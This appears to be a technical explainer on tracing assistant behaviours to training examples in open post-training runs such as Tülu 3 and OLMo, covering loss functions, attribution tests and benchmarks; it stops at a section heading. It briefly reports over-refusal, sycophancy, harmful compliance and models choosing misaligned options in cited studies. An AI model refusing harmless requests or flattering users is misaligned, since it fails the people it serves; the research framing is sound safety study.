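# Tracing Assistant Behaviors to Training Examples in Fully Open Post-Training Runs

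## What happens in post-training, and what do open releases contain?

Pretraining, which comes first and is far larger, produces a language model that can continue almost any document. Post-training turns that model into an assistant by teaching it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Developers do this with examples, which can be prompts with finished answers, pairs of better and worse answers, or problems whose answers can be checked automatically. Training data attribution is the attempt to estimate how the model's behavior would change if its developers had removed, added or reweighted particular examples.

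When an OLMo model, one of the open language models built by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), declines to write a phishing email, researchers may want to know which of its several million training examples taught it to decline. They may also want to know which examples made a model more willing to cooperate with harmful requests. Ai2 (2026) describes a case in which preference training improved an OLMo model's general abilities but also made it more likely to comply with such requests, for instance when the user presented dangerous instructions as part of a story. Goodfire, an interpretability company, then traced part of the change to individual examples. Researchers can investigate such questions only if the developer has published the training examples, and checking the answers requires enough published material to repeat the training.

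### Refusal, over-refusal and sycophancy

A refusal is a response that declines to do what the user asked, as with the phishing email. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, usually one that resembles a harmful request. For example, a programmer asks how to kill a Python process, and the model replies that it cannot help with killing. Sycophancy is agreeing with the user instead of being accurate. For example, a user says that the Great Wall of China is surely visible from the Moon, and the model agrees, although it answers correctly when asked the same question without the user's opinion.

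Training data for refusals covers more than unsafe requests. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) drew on a taxonomy of requests that a model should not simply fulfil, which also includes requests that are incomplete, that the system cannot support, that have no determinate answer, or that treat the model as a person. The paper also reports that contrastive prompts, such as those in the CoCoNot dataset, helped keep the model from refusing safe requests. A single "refusal rate" can therefore reflect several things the model learned from quite different examples.

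### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces the base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (word pieces) of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Mid-training then uses 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, followed by a shorter stage on long documents. Ai2 deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the mid-training mixture, so some assistant-like habits may predate post-training.

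The base model can also affect how the finished assistant behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, varying only the text about AI systems, and gave them all identical post-training. In one version, about 1% of the tokens came from synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well. After post-training, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option in 34% of test scenarios, and the model with the added documents did so in 9%. The added documents had covered those same scenarios, which favors that model in the comparison. But both models received the same post-training examples, so those examples cannot explain the gap.

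Post-training proper usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. In the notation of Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, lightly adapted, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta\left(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}\right).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D$ for the dataset, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for its example response, which has $N$ tokens. The term $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the $t$-th response token after the prompt and the earlier response tokens $y_{<t}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the dataset. Developers typically train only on the response tokens and use the prompt as context. Training on an example refusal therefore makes its wording more probable after the same prompt, and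 often after similar prompts too, because all prompts share one set of weights.

How the loss is averaged changes how much each example counts. For two responses with $n_1$ and $n_2$ tokens and summed losses $l_1$ and $l_2$, software that processes them together computes $(l_1+l_2)/(n_1+n_2)$, which weights every token equally. Software that processes them separately and then averages the results computes $\frac{1}{2}(l_1/n_1 + l_2/n_2)$, which weights every response equally. Lambert and colleagues traced a performance gap between training frameworks largely to this difference. They chose a summed loss, under which a 1,000-token essay contributes twenty times as many terms as a 50-token refusal.

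The next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

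The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from the reference. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 use a length-normalized version, which replaces $\beta$ with $\beta/|y^+|$ in the first term and $\beta/|y^-|$ in the second, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response.

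At the first step, the model equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If both responses have 100 tokens and $\beta$ is 5, the value in both releases, then raising the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and lowering that of the rejected response by 10 makes the quantity inside $\sigma$ equal to 1 and reduces the loss to 0.31. The loss also falls to 0.31 if the log-probability of the chosen response stays the same and that of the rejected response drops by 20, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes.

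A reader therefore cannot infer the effect of a pair from its chosen response alone. Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on reasoning from Qwen3 32B, a stronger open-weight model, made their reasoning model worse. But DPO improved the model when they paired the same kind of responses, as the chosen ones, with much poorer rejected responses from Qwen3 0.6B.

The labels in a preference dataset also reflect the tendencies of the people or models that assigned them. For most of the Tülu 3 pairs, Lambert and colleagues collected four responses per prompt from a pool of models and had GPT-4o rate each one for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They labeled the response with the highest average rating as chosen and a random lower-scoring response as rejected. GPT-4o did not rate harmlessness separately, so the scoring rule doesn't guarantee that a refusal scores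 higher than a helpful answer to a harmful request.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes last. The model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more probable. In OLMo 3, the model answers each prompt several times, and the training signal for an answer is its reward minus the group's average reward. If two answers out of eight pass, each of those two gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight pass, every signal is zero, and Ettinger and colleagues discard the group. They also use a language model to score open-ended chat, so not every reward in this stage is verifiable. The published RLVR data consists of prompts and means of checking answers. During the run, the model generates the answers that change its weights.

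### What the developers publish

Tülu 3 has the most detailed public recipe of its generation. Lambert and colleagues released the SFT mixture, preference mixtures, RLVR prompts, training and evaluation code, settings, and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after each stage, for models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Of the 939,344 SFT prompts, 110,983 (about 12%) come from three safety and noncompliance datasets, CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak.

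Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta has released without the pretraining data. An investigator can therefore trace a Tülu 3 habit only as far back as the first SFT example. Given what Tice and colleagues found about base models, this limit matters for habits such as refusal, which Llama may already have had in some form.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) presents models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, released with their weights, full training data, code, logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Their post-training follows the Tülu 3 recipe. Each size has its own SFT and DPO mixtures, so an explanation for the 7B model may not apply to the 32B model. OLMo 3 is released just as openly and includes two main kinds of assistant: Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Its post-training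 datasets are called Dolci.

| Model | SFT examples | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 939,344 | 271,409 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 939,344 | 334,302 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 2,268,468 | 150,000 |
| OLMo 3 32B Think | 2,253,916 | 200,000 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | about 2.15 million | 260,000 |

The SFT figure for OLMo 3 Instruct comes from Zhang and colleagues and from Tice and colleagues, who each trained on that mixture. The other figures come from the developers. Tice and colleagues used 270,000 preference pairs, slightly more than the 260,000 in Ai2's settings for the 7B model. They also count about 150,000 safety examples in the SFT mixture and 26,000 among the preference pairs. For reinforcement learning, Ettinger and colleagues list 171,950 prompts for Instruct and 104,869 for Think.

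These counts overstate the amount of distinct material. The Think mixture repeats many mathematics and coding prompts with different responses, up to 16 times each, and Tülu 3 includes each of 24 hand-written items ten times. Deleting one of these examples leaves the others with the same prompt in the data, so the retrained model may behave just as before.

The releases also overlap. Ai2 built the OLMo 3 Instruct SFT data on the OLMo 2 mixture, and the OLMo 3 Think data takes its safety prompts from Tülu 3. Finding the same result in Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 is therefore weaker confirmation than finding it in two unrelated datasets. However, Ai2 had another model, DeepSeek R1, write new responses to the Tülu 3 safety prompts for Think, so the same prompt can teach different behavior in each release.

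How many other releases qualify depends on which training stages must be open. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) considered several open models and concluded that only OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 open the data for pretraining, mid-training and post-training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) needed only the post-training stages and found ten usable model lines, including Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and Zephyr. SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, went through SFT and preference training but not reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues could measure its preference stage separately, but they did not count SmolLM3 among the ten.

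### What the weights leave out

Most "open" models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them but the training data stays private. An investigator with the weights can measure how often a model refuses and look for the internal activity that accompanies a refusal. The weights contain no record of the training examples, and attempts to recover such a record from a model's behavior have gone poorly.

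Zhang and colleagues tested this under realistic conditions by post-training the OLMo 3 7B base model with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. They held back 250 examples for each of four tasks and checked whether 13 detection methods could tell them from training examples. They scored the methods by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random training example above a random held-back one, where guessing gives 0.5. The best method averaged 0.558. It reached 0.758 on question-answering data after SFT, but results after DPO and reinforcement learning stayed near chance. Shi and colleagues studied OLMo 2, including its pretraining, and got no higher than 0.68 on average.

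The methods in both studies use the model's outputs and token probabilities but not its gradients, so the results do not rule out further traces in the weights. But detection is also easier than attribution. It starts with a candidate text, and a correct result shows only that the text was in the training set, where it may have had no effect on the behavior in question.

With checkpoints from each stage, researchers can tell which stage changed a model's behavior, which they can't do with the final model alone. The 8B Tülu 3 model scores 93.1 on its developers' safety average after SFT, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RLVR, so most of the decline happens during DPO.

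The work of Kou and colleagues on dialect shows how the published pieces fit together. Judged by their replies, post-trained models treat users of different dialects much alike, answering nearly everyone in Standard English. Kou and colleagues then compared consecutive checkpoints by the change in average log-probability per token,

$$\hat r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\Big[\log \pi_{\text{after}}(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)\Big],$$

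for replies that matched the user's dialect and replies that did not. On all ten model lines, DPO favored matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish. That result depends on an adjustment for how probable and how long the replies already were; without it, the largest OLMo 2 model shows the reverse.

Using the preference data, they found that only 0.81% of the prompts in the OLMo 2 7B mixture triggered their dialect detectors. They then used the code and the 1B model's SFT checkpoint to rerun DPO with extra pairs that rewarded matching the user's dialect. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs had no measurable effect on features outside the added pairs, while adding 60,000 raised matching in all four training runs, by amounts that differed fourfold. They could not have measured this dose-response curve by studying only the finished weights.

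Lambert and colleagues made a similar intervention to study refusals. They retrained the 8B SFT model without any of its safety datasets, and the safety average fell from 93.1 to 74.7 while most other scores barely moved. The experiment ties the behavior to a block of roughly a hundred thousand examples but doesn't identify which of them mattered. The score of 74.7 without those examples also suggests that much of what the tests measure comes from other data or from Llama itself.

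### How large is one run?

Interventions like these are possible because post-training is small. An optimizer step is one update of the weights, computed from one batch of data. For the 8B Tülu 3 model, SFT takes about 14,700 steps (two passes over 939,344 examples in batches of 128), and DPO takes about 2,120 steps (one pass over 271,409 pairs, also in batches of 128).

For the SFT run of OLMo 3 7B Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues list 3.4 billion tokens and a batch size of one million tokens, which gives about 3,400 steps if the total covers both passes over the data. This is consistent with the roughly 4 billion tokens that Tice and colleagues report for two passes over the same mixture plus some added questions. The DPO run has 260,000 pairs and about 2,030 steps. The maximum combined length of a prompt and response gives only an upper bound on its token count.

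| Run | Tokens | Optimizer steps |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B pretraining | 5.93 trillion | 1.4 to 1.5 million |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct SFT | 3.4 billion | about 3,400 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct DPO | at most 8.5 billion | about 2,030 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | at most 7.7 billion | about 14,700 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | at most 1.1 billion | about 2,120 |

Pretraining the OLMo 3 7B model took about 1,700 times as many tokens as its Instruct SFT. The difference in computing time is of the same order. Pretraining comes to about 214,000 GPU-hours at the 7,700 tokens per second per GPU that Ettinger and colleagues report. The 8B Tülu 3 model needed 32 GPUs for 6 hours of SFT and 8 GPUs for 10 hours of DPO, a total of 272 GPU-hours. That would cost less than 550 dollars at the two dollars per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume.

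Groups outside Ai2 have made such runs on modest hardware. Zhang and colleagues ran all three stages on 32 A100s, an older type of GPU, and Tice and colleagues repeated SFT and DPO for each of their pretrained models. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models takes more compute, because the model must generate long answers before it can learn from them. One pass for OLMo 3 7B Think took about a week on five machines, or about 6,700 GPU-hours at eight GPUs per machine.

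Two things complicate comparisons that rely on retraining. A released checkpoint is not always the end point of a single run. The SFT checkpoint for OLMo 3 Think, for example, is a weighted average of two models trained at different learning rates. Scores also vary with the random seed. When Lambert and colleagues changed only the seed for SFT, the 8B model's average score ranged from 59.8 to 60.1, and the 70B model's from 70.0 to 72.6. A change of one or two points after someone deletes a few examples could therefore be noise, and telling the difference takes several runs.

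One retraining takes little compute, and a well-equipped group could run a few dozen, but retraining once per example is infeasible. Removing each of the 939,344 Tülu 3 examples in turn and repeating the 8B SFT run each time would take about 180 million GPU-hours, more than 800 times the estimate for pretraining OLMo 3 7B.

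## What does it mean to say that an example caused a behavior?

An example contributed to a model's refusals if the model would have refused less often had its developers left that example out. Retraining without each example in turn would test this directly but takes too much compute, so other methods try to approximate the result with less. Reading the example can't establish whether it contributed, because the answer depends on a training run that never took place. A model might have refused just as often without a training response that declines to write a phishing email, even though that response looks like a cause of refusals.

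### The counterfactual

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write the definition as a function of the training data. Each of the $n$ examples has an importance weight, and the vector $\mathbf{w}$ collects these weights. A weight of 1 means that the example counts as usual, 0 means that it is absent, and 2 means that its loss counts double. The learning algorithm $A$ turns $\mathbf{w}$ into a trained model $A(\mathbf{w})$. It includes every other setting of the run, such as the starting checkpoint, the learning rate and the optimizer. The behavior measure $\phi$ turns the trained model into one number, such as the share of phishing requests it refuses. Together they give

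$$f(\mathbf{w}) = \phi\big(A(\mathbf{w})\big).$$

Let $\mathbf{1}$ be the vector of ones, and let $\mathbf{1}_{-G}$ be the same vector with zeros for a group $G$ of one or more examples. The effect of the group is $f(\mathbf{1}) - f(\mathbf{1}_{-G})$. Computing $f$ for a new $\mathbf{w}$ means training again, so an attribution method uses a function $\hat f$ that is quick to evaluate and should come close to $f$.

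To use this notation, we have to specify some things that the word "caused" leaves open. If we ask how SFT examples affected the final model's refusals, $A$ has to include the DPO and reinforcement learning that followed. We also have to specify how we remove an example. Setting its weight to zero leaves every other example in its original batch, while deleting it from the file moves later examples into different batches and may shorten the run. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that in reinforcement learning, changing one training episode changes how the model acts afterwards, and therefore the data it learns from next.

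### One model, or the average over many

Two runs on the same data usually give two different models, because the order of the examples differs, and so may the random starting values of any added parameters. In that case $f(\mathbf{w})$ is a random quantity, and Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected error of a prediction into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(\mathbf{w}) - f(\mathbf{w}))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(\mathbf{w}) - \mathbb{E}[f(\mathbf{w})]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big[f(\mathbf{w})\big].$$

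A better attribution method can shrink the first part but not the second, which comes from the randomness of training. If the refusal rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of two percentage points, even a prediction based on a perfect account of the data will typically be off by about that much for a single run.

One response is to predict only the average over seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom propose another, single-model attribution, which fixes the data order, the initialization and every other source of randomness, so that $f$ becomes deterministic and the second part of the error disappears. The question is then how this particular model would have turned out with different training data. Someone investigating a released OLMo checkpoint wants that answer, whereas a developer deciding whether to keep a dataset for the next model wants the average. Perfect single-model predictions,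 repeated over many seeds, would also give the average, but the average doesn't determine what happens in any one run.

The distinction matters in practice because scores depend on the run that produced them. *f-INE* (2025) reports that three established attribution methods gave inconsistent scores for the same data when only the shuffling changed. A list of "responsible" examples from one run may therefore be a product of the random data order. Averaging across runs can also hide an effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) identified training examples that drastically change the distribution of outcomes across runs without necessarily changing its mean. For instance, a model might refuse 80% of the time whatever the seed. Removing some examples might make that rate 60% or 100%, depending on the seed, while the average across runs stays at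 80%.

### How a behavior becomes a number

The measure $\phi$ needs a query set, the prompts and responses on which to compute it. For refusal, the simplest choice is the log-probability of one fixed refusal $r$ after a harmful prompt $x$:

$$\phi_{\text{refusal}}(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x).$$

This is the training loss on that prompt and response with its sign reversed. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), most attribution work has used the loss on a query as its measure. Adding a fixed compliant answer $c$ gives a comparison,

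$$\phi_{\text{difference}}(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x),$$

which cancels any change that raises or lowers both log-probabilities equally. A third option is to sample $K$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_K$ from the model and have a judge, usually another language model, decide whether each is a refusal:

$$\phi_{\text{judge}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(x, y_k), \qquad J = 1 \text{ for a refusal and } 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

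Researchers can differentiate $\phi_{\text{refusal}}$ and $\phi_{\text{difference}}$ with ordinary backpropagation, because the probability of a fixed text varies smoothly with the model's weights. They can't do that with a judge's verdicts on sampled text, because a tiny change in the weights either leaves a sampled answer unchanged or replaces a word. The expected verdict does have a gradient, $\mathbb{E}[J(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$, which reinforcement learning uses, but estimating it takes many samples. Gradient-based attribution therefore usually uses fixed text as a proxy for what users see.

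The proxy can change without any change in the behavior. Suppose a model refuses in 90% of samples, opening with "I can't help with that" in 60% and with "I'm sorry, but no" in 30%. After retraining, the shares are 6% and 84%. The log-probability of the first opening has fallen by 2.3, but the model still refuses in 90% of samples. The difference measure can also change a lot when the behavior changes little, if the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If a model could give only $r$ or $c$, and the probability of $r$ fell from 99.9% to 99%, the difference would drop from 6.9 to 4.6, while users would see only nine more compliant answers per thousand.

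The choice of query text can matter more than the choice of formula. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid 70 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and ranked the mixture with five gradient-based methods. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 if all the unsafe examples come first and about 0.007 for a random order. Every method scored at least 0.999 when the queries were held-out unsafe responses from the same source as the hidden examples, but none scored above 0.007 when the queries were the model's own unsafe answers. Jiao and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the gradients of model-written text. Explaining an answer the model actually gave requires using such text as the query.

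*Concept Influence* measures an example's effect on a concept rather than on a particular response. It represents the concept as a direction in the model's internal activations, such as a probe for "evil" behavior. The measure therefore doesn't depend on a response's exact wording, but it relies on the direction tracking what the model goes on to say.

Having a judge score sampled answers comes closest to measuring what people mean by a behavior, and the judge can count refusals in any wording. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* measured harmful compliance on 120 prompts with 100 sampled answers each, which makes the sampling error for those prompts small. With only 100 answers in total and a true rate of 20%, the standard error would be four percentage points, enough to hide many effects of editing the data. The judge can also score the wrong thing. In *data filtering works a lot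 worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee had to rewrite their judge's instructions because, whatever habit they were measuring, it gave lower scores to a model that hadn't yet gone through SFT when that model wandered off task.

### How researchers test an attribution

Leave-one-out retraining follows the definition directly by removing one example, training again and comparing the results. This takes a lot of compute, and random variation between runs can hide the example's effect. Suppose the refusal rate has a standard deviation of one percentage point across seeds, and removing an example lowers it by a hundredth of a point. Researchers would need about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it to make that difference twice its standard error. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* notes in its review of earlier work that some practical influence calculations instead estimate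 the effect of removing an example while holding the model close to its original predictions.

Most tests therefore remove many examples at once. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) does so at random, in four steps:

1. Draw $m$ random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset $S_j$ and compute the actual behavior measure $f(S_j)$.
3. Predict the measure without training by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset, $\hat f(S_j) = \sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i$.
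4. Rank the subsets by predicted value and by actual value, and compute the correlation between the two rankings. With several queries, average the results.

For example, four subsets might have predicted refusal rates of 80, 78, 75 and 71% and actual rates of 62, 64, 60 and 55%. The rankings differ only in the order of the first two subsets, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and the score is $1 - 6 \cdot 2/(4 \cdot 15) = 0.8$. All four predictions are at least 14 points too high, but this doesn't affect the score because it depends only on the rankings.

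*Datamodels* (2022), which established this framework, found that sums of fitted individual scores predicted the outputs of image classifiers almost perfectly. It compared each prediction with the average output of 100 models trained on the same test subset. With only one model per subset, training noise lowers the evaluation score of even a perfect method. If the seed causes as much variance as the choice of subset, the Pearson correlation between perfect predictions and single runs can't exceed $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a correction for this loss, so that researchers can use noisy runs to estimate the score a method would get against the average outcome.

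An LDS figure is also hard to interpret without the size of the subsets. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) trains on 100 random halves of the data. Ilyas and Engstrom mostly remove far less than half. Their method scores near 1 when they drop 1% of the examples, but its score declines as they drop more. A linear prediction works best close to the original dataset, so a high score for small removals doesn't guarantee a high score for large ones.

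Jiao and colleagues say that scaling this test further is infeasible because it requires hundreds of models. The test is more feasible for post-training. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on each of 100 half-size subsets of the Tülu 3 SFT data would take roughly 9,600 GPU-hours, a small fraction of the compute needed to pretrain a model of that size. Averaging 100 runs per subset, as in *Datamodels*, would take 100 times as long, or about four times the compute used to pretrain OLMo 3 7B.

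LDS measures whether scores predict the effects of random changes, but an investigator usually wants to know whether deliberately removing the top-ranked examples reduces the behavior. That test needs a baseline model retrained with the same number of examples removed at random, because losing any data shortens training and can weaken the behavior. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, which produced a model that gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. They then removed 6,000 of the 12,000 examples according to several rankings. Removal based on EK-FAC, a gradient-based method, cut the rate by about a third, to 12.2%, but random removal also cut it to 13.9%. Removal based on a language model's judgment brought it to zero.

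When targeted removal clearly beats the baseline, the removed group contributed to the behavior, given the rest of the dataset, but not necessarily every example in the group mattered. When removal doesn't clearly beat the baseline, the result is harder to interpret, because the ranking may be poor, the remaining examples may teach the same behavior, or the model may have had the behavior before this stage of training.

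Adding examples tests the reverse, whether a group is enough to produce the behavior. Rosser and Lee used this test for refusal in OLMo 3, where adding highly ranked examples to a coding-only training set brought refusals back. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, use a version that needs less compute. They train the finished model for one more step on the selected examples $S$ and, separately, on an equally large random selection $R$. Their score is the log-probability of the original answer after training on $S$ minus its log-probability after training on $R$. A positive score means that the selected examples support the answer more than the random ones do. As a check, they trained on the query itself, and in 98.5% of cases this raised the query's log-probability more than training on a random example did. Their models included OLMo 2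 1B, fine-tuned on a Tülu 3 mixture. An addition test shows what examples can do, which may differ from what they did in the original run. Almost any set of refusals would teach a compliant model to refuse, including refusals that had no effect in the original run because the model had already learned to refuse.

With preference data, researchers can also swap the chosen and rejected labels. Swapping keeps the prompts, responses and number of training steps the same, so it avoids the loss of data that complicates removal. It is also a stronger change, because at the first step of DPO it exactly reverses a pair's gradient, while removal sets that gradient to zero. When Goodfire intervened on the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs in the OLMo 2 7B preference data, removing them cut a form of harmful compliance by 63% and swapping them cut it by 78%. The larger reduction is weaker evidence that the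 original pairs caused the compliance, because swapped pairs teach refusal and could suppress compliance that came from elsewhere.

### Redundant examples

Suppose 5,000 examples in a dataset teach the same habit equally well, and any 500 of them are enough to teach it fully. If a developer removes 4,000 of them and retrains the model, it behaves as before because the remaining 1,000 are enough. Removing any single example also changes nothing, so each of the 5,000 has a leave-one-out effect of zero. But removing all of them eliminates the habit, so the examples cause it as a group.

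The result is similar if the habit fades gradually as examples are removed. Suppose the model shows the habit with probability $1 - e^{-k/100}$ when $k$ of the examples are present. With 500 examples the probability is 99.3%, and with 1,000 it is above 99.99%. At $k = 5{,}000$, adding or removing one example changes the probability by about $2 \times 10^{-24}$. An influence function is the rate at which the behavior measure changes as one example's weight changes, so even an exact one would give each example a score of about that size. The 5,000 scores together would predict that removing the whole group lowers the probability by about $10^{-20}$, when it actually lowers it by almost 1.

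LDS would also miss the group. Each random half of the data would contain about 2,500 of the 5,000 examples, give or take a few dozen, and the habit would appear in full every time. Any differences between the retrained models would come from noise.

Other definitions of credit handle redundancy differently. An example's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it when the examples are added in random order. If the habit appears only when the 500th example is added, each of the 5,000 examples is equally likely to be the 500th, so each receives 1/5,000 of the credit. The credits now add up to the full effect, but they still don't show how the examples combine. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that different patterns of group effects can produce identical individual scores. For instance, if either of two examples is enough to teach a habit, each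 has a Shapley value of one half. Each also has a value of one half if the habit requires both, but only in this second case does removing one example destroy the habit.

When many examples teach the same behavior, a failed removal doesn't show that the removed examples were irrelevant. In the case of the 5,000 examples, a method that found 80% of the responsible data would look useless in a removal test, because the remaining 1,000 examples would still produce the habit. Yet adding any 500 of the examples it found to a dataset without the habit would produce it. Removing larger and larger groups, up to the whole category, can also reveal a threshold that one fixed cutoff would miss.

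Rankings tend to make the problem worse because, as Schoenegger and Roth observe, the highest-ranked examples often repeat one another. In one of their cases, the top five included several nearly identical prompts. Deleting such a cluster leaves in place any less similar examples that taught the same thing. In Rosser and Lee's financial-advice experiment, random removal took out 3,019 of the 6,000 harmful examples, and the model kept about three quarters of its misaligned behavior. The harmless half of the data shrank equally, so the proportions hardly changed, but the result still suggests that half of the harmful examples were enough to teach most of the behavior. Redundancy may also be one reason their attempts to filter most habits out of OLMo 3 did little better than random removal.

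### What DATE-LM measured

The DATE-LM benchmark avoids the heavy computation that LDS requires by judging attribution methods on three practical tasks: selecting useful training data, finding unsafe examples, and tracing a model's factual statements to their sources. Jiao and colleagues compared gradient-based methods with simpler ones, including BM25 (a search formula that counts shared words), cosine similarity between the model's internal activations, and ready-made classifiers.

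For the selection task at the SFT stage, Jiao and colleagues used each method to pick 10,000 examples from 200,000 drawn from unfiltered Tülu 3 data, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each selection. To test how well the methods find unsafe data, they planted fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 conversations. A harder version also included safe refusals of harmful requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in topic and style. For factual tracing, they planted consistent errors, such as replacing Microsoft with Google, and tested whether each method could find the training examples behind the model's false answers.

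| Task and score | Best attribution method | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data, average accuracy, 1B model at 30,000 steps | Gradient similarity, 50.26 | Educational-value classifier, 50.63 |
| SFT data for MMLU (general knowledge), accuracy, 8B model | LESS, 60.0 | Activation similarity, 62.4 |
| SFT data for GSM8K (mathematics), accuracy, 8B model | LESS, 59.5 | BM25, 60.2 |
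| Unsafe examples, precision-recall area, 1B Llama model | LESS, 0.695 | WildGuard safety classifier, 0.827 |
| Unsafe examples among safe refusals, same measure and model | Gradient similarity, 0.510 | WildGuard safety classifier, 0.817 |
| Sources of planted errors, share found in the top 50, 1B Llama model | Gradient similarity, 0.584 | Activation similarity, 0.552 |

No method won on every task. LESS, a refinement of gradient similarity, did no better than random selection for MMLU, where three random samples averaged 60.2. Safe refusals hardly changed WildGuard's score, but the attribution methods flagged many of them as unsafe. This is a serious weakness for research on refusal, because an example that teaches a model to refuse and one that teaches it to comply can have almost the same prompt. Gradient methods did best on planted errors, where Jiao and colleagues had deliberately disrupted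 the overlap in wording that search methods rely on.

The retraining results complicate these rankings. On one set of unsafe examples, XSTest-response, WildGuard scored 0.930 at detection and LESS only 0.615 with the 8B model. Jiao and colleagues then retrained after removing the 30 examples that each method ranked highest. The share of fully harmful answers stayed at 86% after removing WildGuard's picks but fell to 72% after removing LESS's. The order also reversed on an older factual benchmark, where BM25 found 87% of the labeled supporting examples and LESS less than 4%, yet removing LESS's top ten examples reduced correct answers more than removing BM25's. The methods that best detect examples resembling a behavior are evidently not always the best at finding the examples that produce it.

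The retraining evidence also has gaps. The reported figures are averages over five rounds of sampling answers, so they don't capture variation between training runs, and the safety comparison has no baseline in which random examples are removed. The unsafe examples and false facts were also planted, so the behaviors being traced came from a small, known group of examples. A habit that a model picks up from ordinary post-training data may come from thousands of overlapping examples, with no known set of sources to check the tracing results against.

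## How do gradients score training examples against a behavior?

A gradient can predict how one small training step would change a behavior measure. Most attribution methods for language models start from this prediction. They differ in how they extend it to a whole training run and in what they leave out to keep the calculation manageable.

### One training step

As before, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\phi$ for the behavior measure. Let $\ell(z,\theta)$ be the loss on a training example $z$. One step of plain gradient descent on $z$, with learning rate $\eta$, moves the weights to $\theta - \eta\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$. If the step is small, the measure changes by about

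$$\Delta\phi \approx -\eta\,\nabla\phi(\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z,\theta).$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with $\nabla\phi = (2, -1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$. Raising the first weight raises the measure, and raising the second lowers it half as fast. For an example with gradient $(-1, 0)$, the dot product is $-2$, so the step raises the measure by 0.2. For an example with gradient $(1, 1)$, the dot product is 1, so the step lowers the measure by 0.1. For an example with gradient $(1, 2)$, the step moves both weights, but their effects on the measure cancel.

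When $\phi$ is the log-probability of a fixed refusal, which is the negative of its loss, the formula compares the loss gradients of the refusal and $z$. If they point in roughly the same direction, their dot product is positive and training on $z$ makes the refusal more probable, so $z$ counts as support for the refusal. When a step averages the loss over a batch of $b$ examples, each example contributes $1/b$ of its dot product.

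### Adding up the steps

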